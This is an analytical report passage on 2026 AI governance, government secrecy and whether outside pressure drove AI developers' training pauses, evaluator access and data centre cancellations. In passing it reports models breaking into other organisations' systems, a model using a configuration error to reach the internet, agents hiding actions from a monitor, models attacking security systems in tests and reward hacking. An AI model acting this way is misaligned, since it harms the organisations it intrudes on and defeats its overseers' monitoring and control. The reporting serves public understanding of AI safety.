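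These rules weaken the last step in the argument that public attention forces AI programmes into the open. A legislator whose voters worry about AI has a good reason to demand answers, but if she gets them in a closed briefing, she can't tell those voters what she learned. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But members rarely do this, since they could lose their access to secrets and the trust of their colleagues.

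People who work on classified programmes face tighter limits on what they can disclose than employees of private companies. They can take certain complaints to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but whistleblower laws generally don't protect them if they give classified information to a reporter. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American states can regulate private developers but have little power over a federal agency's own programme.

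A government can disclose that an AI programme exists without disclosing what its systems can do or where they have failed. The United States has published much about its programmes and policies. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to update its rules on autonomous weapons and review them every year. It also calls for reporting requirements for AI in national security systems, according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. These instructions don't show how well a particular system works or how often it makes mistakes.

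Officials can also learn about a private company's new model before the public does. The executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access before a developer gives certain models to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This voluntary arrangement may help officials prepare for a dangerous capability, but during that period they and the developer could know about the capability while most legislators and voters don't.

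Some information about the Pentagon's AI work has become harder to find. A September executive order made "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI, so the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The new name doesn't mean the office has a superhuman system. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the redesigned website lists only two leaders and no longer gives basic details of the office's priorities and structure. Spokespeople also declined to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence.

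Maven is one of the best-known military AI programmes in the world, so its existence isn't in question. Withholding its director's name makes it harder for soldiers, suppliers and Congress to know who is responsible when something goes wrong. An anonymous source told Vincent that the previous director had left and that several senior posts were empty, so the office may simply have been reorganising. An insider's willingness to talk to a specialist reporter covering the programme fits the argument from attention quite well.

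Vincent also reported on an internal memorandum that set deadlines for organising the planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had proposed the command two months before the memorandum. Here too, the government itself had announced the programme, and the press added details of its timetable.

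### What is public about the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will coordinate federal policy and won't do AI research. The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

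The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting it agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government about breaches and other problems.

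Much of what outsiders know about the task force's charter comes from press reports. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the White House had not released detailed information about the task force. The task force's findings will go to Trump and his chief of staff. Officials could publish some of them, but could also classify the parts about weapons, cyberattacks or foreign intelligence. Lori Trahan criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

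The force has been much more demanding about companies' secrets. After Anthropic reported the visa forms, the force said on 9 October that notifying affected parties and repairing the damage was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how officials would enforce this. The reported charter then proposed examining whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government, which suggests the force was still relying on pressure and the companies' promises.

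The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force by a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. The 23-day gap is short compared with most delays in the incident table, but announcing a new office is much less embarrassing than admitting a break-in.

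None of the incidents in the table was an accident in classified work, which would be a harder test of whether public attention forces disclosure. If a model under test at a military laboratory broke into a company's systems, the company could still announce it, as Hugging Face did, but it might never learn whose model was responsible, because the laboratory could lawfully decline to say. If the accident stayed inside the laboratory, there would be no outside victim to announce it, and the public would learn of it only if an official declassified it or an employee risked prosecution to disclose it.

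## How outside pressure has changed what AI developers do

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 and promised to let independent researchers work inside the companies. Campaigners, employees and legislators had been asking for more caution, but their pressure may not have caused the pauses. Both companies had also just learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave them a reason to stop work even if nobody outside had objected.

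Public anger has had a clearer effect on data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 16 American projects between July and September, although companies leased a record amount of new capacity in the same months.

### How to trace the cause of a decision

Researchers use process tracing to explain a single decision when there are too few similar ones to compare statistically. They establish the order of events, then look for evidence they would expect under one explanation but not another. For a company's decision, this means examining the timing, the reasons the company gave and what would probably have happened without the pressure.

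By the summer of 2026, almost any cautious step by an AI developer came soon after somebody had demanded it, so timing alone can't show that the demand caused the step. Timing can still rule out a cause, since a protest in September can't explain a decision in August.

A company's stated reasons are also weak evidence, as Bayes' rule shows:

$$\frac{P(\text{pressure}\mid E)}{P(\text{own reasons}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{pressure})}{P(\text{own reasons})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{pressure})}{P(E\mid\text{own reasons})}$$

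Suppose a company changes its practices, and outside pressure and the company's own reasons are equally likely explanations. The company then announces that it acted for safety's sake. If 95% of companies acting for their own reasons would say this, and 85% of companies under pressure would say it too, the chance that pressure was the cause falls only from 50% to 47%. A leaked email in which executives worried about a new law would be much stronger evidence. If such an email were ten times as likely to exist when a company was under pressure, the chance that pressure was the cause would rise from 50% to 91%.

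A company may act both because of outside pressure and for its own reasons, so each grade below is only for whether pressure contributed at all. "Well supported" means documents or the order of events link the change directly to something an outsider did. "Plausible" means pressure may have contributed, but the company had enough reason to act without it. "Unsupported" means only the timing connects the change to the pressure.

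| Change in 2026 | Grade as an effect of outside pressure | Likeliest source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in August | Plausible | Public scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | Unsupported | None identified |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unsupported | None identified |
| Anthropic's pause of some training | Plausible | Public scrutiny after OpenAI's disclosure |
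| Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators | Plausible | Its own employees |
| OpenAI's promise to match that offer | Well supported | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge | Well supported | Competing developers |

In both well-supported cases, the pressure came from rival companies. The public may have influenced some of the other decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

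### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI says it began cutting back immediately after the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the break-in, signs that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and rapid progress in its research. The paper doesn't mention legislators, campaigners or public opinion.

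OpenAI had security problems to fix. Fortune (2026) reports that its models had hacked four other services besides Hugging Face. Outside reviewers then found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, which suggests that the repairs were more than a gesture.

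Before the break-in, OpenAI had also committed to stronger safeguards for a model as capable as Astra. When it delayed Astra in early August, it told the government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So the government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay.

Still, OpenAI was making these decisions under public scrutiny. Members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Five days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company might need to pace AI development, as Park reports on the news site Forkast. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), though this doesn't show that they had asked for a pause. Without this attention, OpenAI would probably still have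 stopped the affected work, but it might have restarted sooner and would have had less reason to tell anyone.

The brief pause ended on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run. Four days later, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was safe enough to release.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The security failure and the repairs explain why the pause began and ended. Public scrutiny may have made OpenAI more thorough, but there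 is no direct evidence of this.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Earlier that month, OpenAI had praised the original Astra on this point. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A successor that did worse would have embarrassed OpenAI and put its customers at risk, so the company had good commercial reasons to hold the model back. Evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra would have met the release standards of a year earlier would strengthen the case that outside pressure played a part, because it would suggest that OpenAI had raised its standards.

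### Anthropic's pause

After discovering break-ins by its own models, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking abilities of its unreleased models. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to harden these systems and monitor them in real time (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

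Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the company had interrupted its work before, when there was little public pressure to do so. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic dates that transfer to several months before the summer's pause, although Axios reported the two together, which makes the transfer look like a response to the break-ins.

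These interruptions make it likely that Anthropic would have paused in July once it knew about the break-ins. But it might not have looked for them without OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure was more a warning to Anthropic than a source of pressure, although the publicity around it must have made a quiet response harder.

### Outside researchers inside the companies

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to admit embedded evaluators to the company. These are independent researchers who work inside a developer and have closer access to its models, records and staff than ordinary outside testers do. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to repost a CNBC article, says Amodei wrote the essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned about the dangers of AI. Their warnings may have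 influenced him.

The idea of outside testing was older than the public argument, though. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial that began on 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in on the same day, so it had probably agreed to the trial before most people knew there was anything to investigate. OpenAI had already described its use of outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

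The evidence that pressure played a part is stronger for OpenAI's promise. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer, including access similar to an employee's, on the day Amodei made it. He probably would not have made that promise, on that day and in those terms, without Amodei's offer.

The two companies have kept their promises to different degrees:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
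|---|---|---|
| Who | Six researchers | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Material selected for each assessment, with limited contact with staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block reports but can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information | Terms vary, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information |

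Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). It has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

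OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have much less access than employees. They can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

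OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. The accord may have given the company an easier standard to meet than Altman's promise. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. All three regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

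Better access for outside investigators doesn't always give the public much more information. METR's investigation at Anthropic found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow this acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

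### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that promise in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer might not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. A company could use this argument as an excuse, but Anthropic's new rule itself depends on how close its competitors are, which is better evidence of competitive pressure than a press statement. The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, and people inside the company had discussed the change for about a year, so it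 wasn't a sudden response to one event.

Anthropic dropped its pledge even though most Americans wanted slower development. Few voters had heard of the policy, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Five months later, Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its training for several weeks, but this would have set it back far less than stopping work on its best models while competitors caught up.

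### Letters, protests and people who can refuse permission

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported building it. No government has adopted such a ban. The closest proposal in Congress is the Sanders and Casar bill, which has not passed.

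In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter with more than 1,100 signatories at its launch, employees of AI companies made the less drastic request that developers and governments coordinate the pace of AI development. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter of this kind. It has since said twice that it supports coordinated pacing, most recently in its September report on the break-ins (Anthropic). Leaders who sign a letter may already agree with it, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence that the employees changed anyone's mind. The developers have since agreed at the White House to use outside auditors, but they did not agree on a pace.

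Protest groups have asked for bigger changes than other outside critics and have had less success. PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models, and StopAI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The companies' own pauses lasted weeks and covered only some of their work, and neither group could have stopped the companies from resuming when they decided they were ready.

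OpenAI needed permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to change from a company controlled by a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a type of business with a stated public purpose. The officials obtained 20 concessions in return, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This is among the best evidence of outside pressure on a frontier developer, because the concessions are in written agreements and OpenAI had an obvious reason to accept them. It is harder for outsiders to see whether directors follow the rule.

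### The objections to slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down. He noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Evidence from the summer gives his argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work they considered unsafe without a law or an industry agreement, and each could concentrate on its own problems. An agreed common pace would also restrain companies that hadn't had an accident, and rivals could use the agreement to limit competition. Anthropic itself says any such arrangement must be lawful.

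President Trump objects mainly because he doesn't want to impede an industry that is driving growth and the stock market. He has also praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". A long pause would cost investors and workers money immediately, while its benefits would be uncertain. It would also help China if Chinese developers didn't take part.

But both men rely on companies to restrain themselves, which becomes harder the more the companies stand to lose by it. Under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if a competitor was close behind. A developer loses little ground in a two-week pause, and the summer's events don't show that a company would stop for six months if its competitors continued. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice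 or because they have to.

### How much construction local opposition has stopped

Campaigners against data centres can reach officials with the power to refuse a project. Opponents held 142 protests in 42 states in one weekend in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Trump said communities opposing the projects "want to end up being backwards and poor".

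Several organisations count the affected projects. The research group Data Center Watch includes delays in its count, and *Q1 2026* (2026) gives its first-quarter figures. The firm Relae counts cancellations, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarises its count. Heatmap Pro also counts cancellations, and its figures appear in *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026).

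| Count | Period in 2026 | What happened to the projects | Number | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September | Cancelled | Not reported | At least $260 billion |

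Relae's count is the most useful for judging cause and effect because it excludes delays and records how each project ended. Local governments formally rejected seven projects and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Even if all five withdrawals were purely commercial, officials still stopped 11 projects. Relae counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025.

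The dollar totals are much less certain. Heatmap puts cancellations between July and September at about $130 billion, twice Relae's estimate. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and a single huge project can change the total a lot. Digital Gateway in Virginia, for example, might have attracted about $100 billion.

Digital Gateway shows how local opposition can help stop a data centre project. Residents fought it for about five years. County officials approved it after a 27-hour hearing in 2023, but opponents sued, and in March 2026 judges upheld a ruling that the county had not given proper public notice of the rezoning. The lawsuits removed the permission that both developers, Compass and QTS, needed to build. Compass then left. QTS began an appeal but gave up, according to ServerNews' *QTS и Compass отказались от создания крупнейшего в мире кампуса ЦОД*. QTS also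 faced a new state tax on data centres' electricity and would have had to pay for the infrastructure alone.

These losses are still small compared with total construction. Heatmap reports that the largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026 alone, whereas developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years. If the cancelled projects had taken four years to build, they would have added about $65 billion a year, or 8% of the companies' expected 2026 spending. This is only a rough guide, because Heatmap thinks its count is too low, and developers may build some of the lost capacity elsewhere.

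Leasing figures also suggest that the boom has continued. Companies leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in North America between July and September, according to the research firm DatacenterHawk, cited in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Leases include unfinished buildings, some of which opponents could still stop. Worldwide, the share of capacity standing empty fell from 3.5% to 1.8% in a year. Companies would evidently use more data centres if they could get them, so local opposition may be slowing growth.

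### Elsewhere or out of sight

A company that can't build in one town will often try another. Three of the four busiest leasing markets in the third quarter were in Texas, despite the backlash there. In Europe, the Nordic countries' share rose from 34% in 2025 to 49%, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). Available power and a cool climate may explain much of that increase, so the figures aren't good evidence that opposition drove companies north.

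Moving data centres abroad may also become harder. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use. South Korean officials said in July that proposed sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres. Companies leased only 1.1 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Europe in the third quarter, so the European market would have to grow enormously to replace a large part of the American one.

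Pressure on AI models could have a different effect, because a developer that delays a release can keep using the model internally. Companies already use their most capable models before customers can buy them. According to thezvi, the recent acceleration in AI progress is clear only when these internal models are included. There is no evidence that campaigners caused the gap between internal and released models, since developers have long tested models before releasing them. But if public pressure only delays releases, the gap could widen, and voters would know less about the systems that worry them most.

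OpenAI's September pause avoided this problem for a few days, because it covered internal use of the company's frontier models as well as training. Embedded evaluators could help for longer if they were free to describe what they found, but Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from telling the public about its results for models that exist only inside the company.
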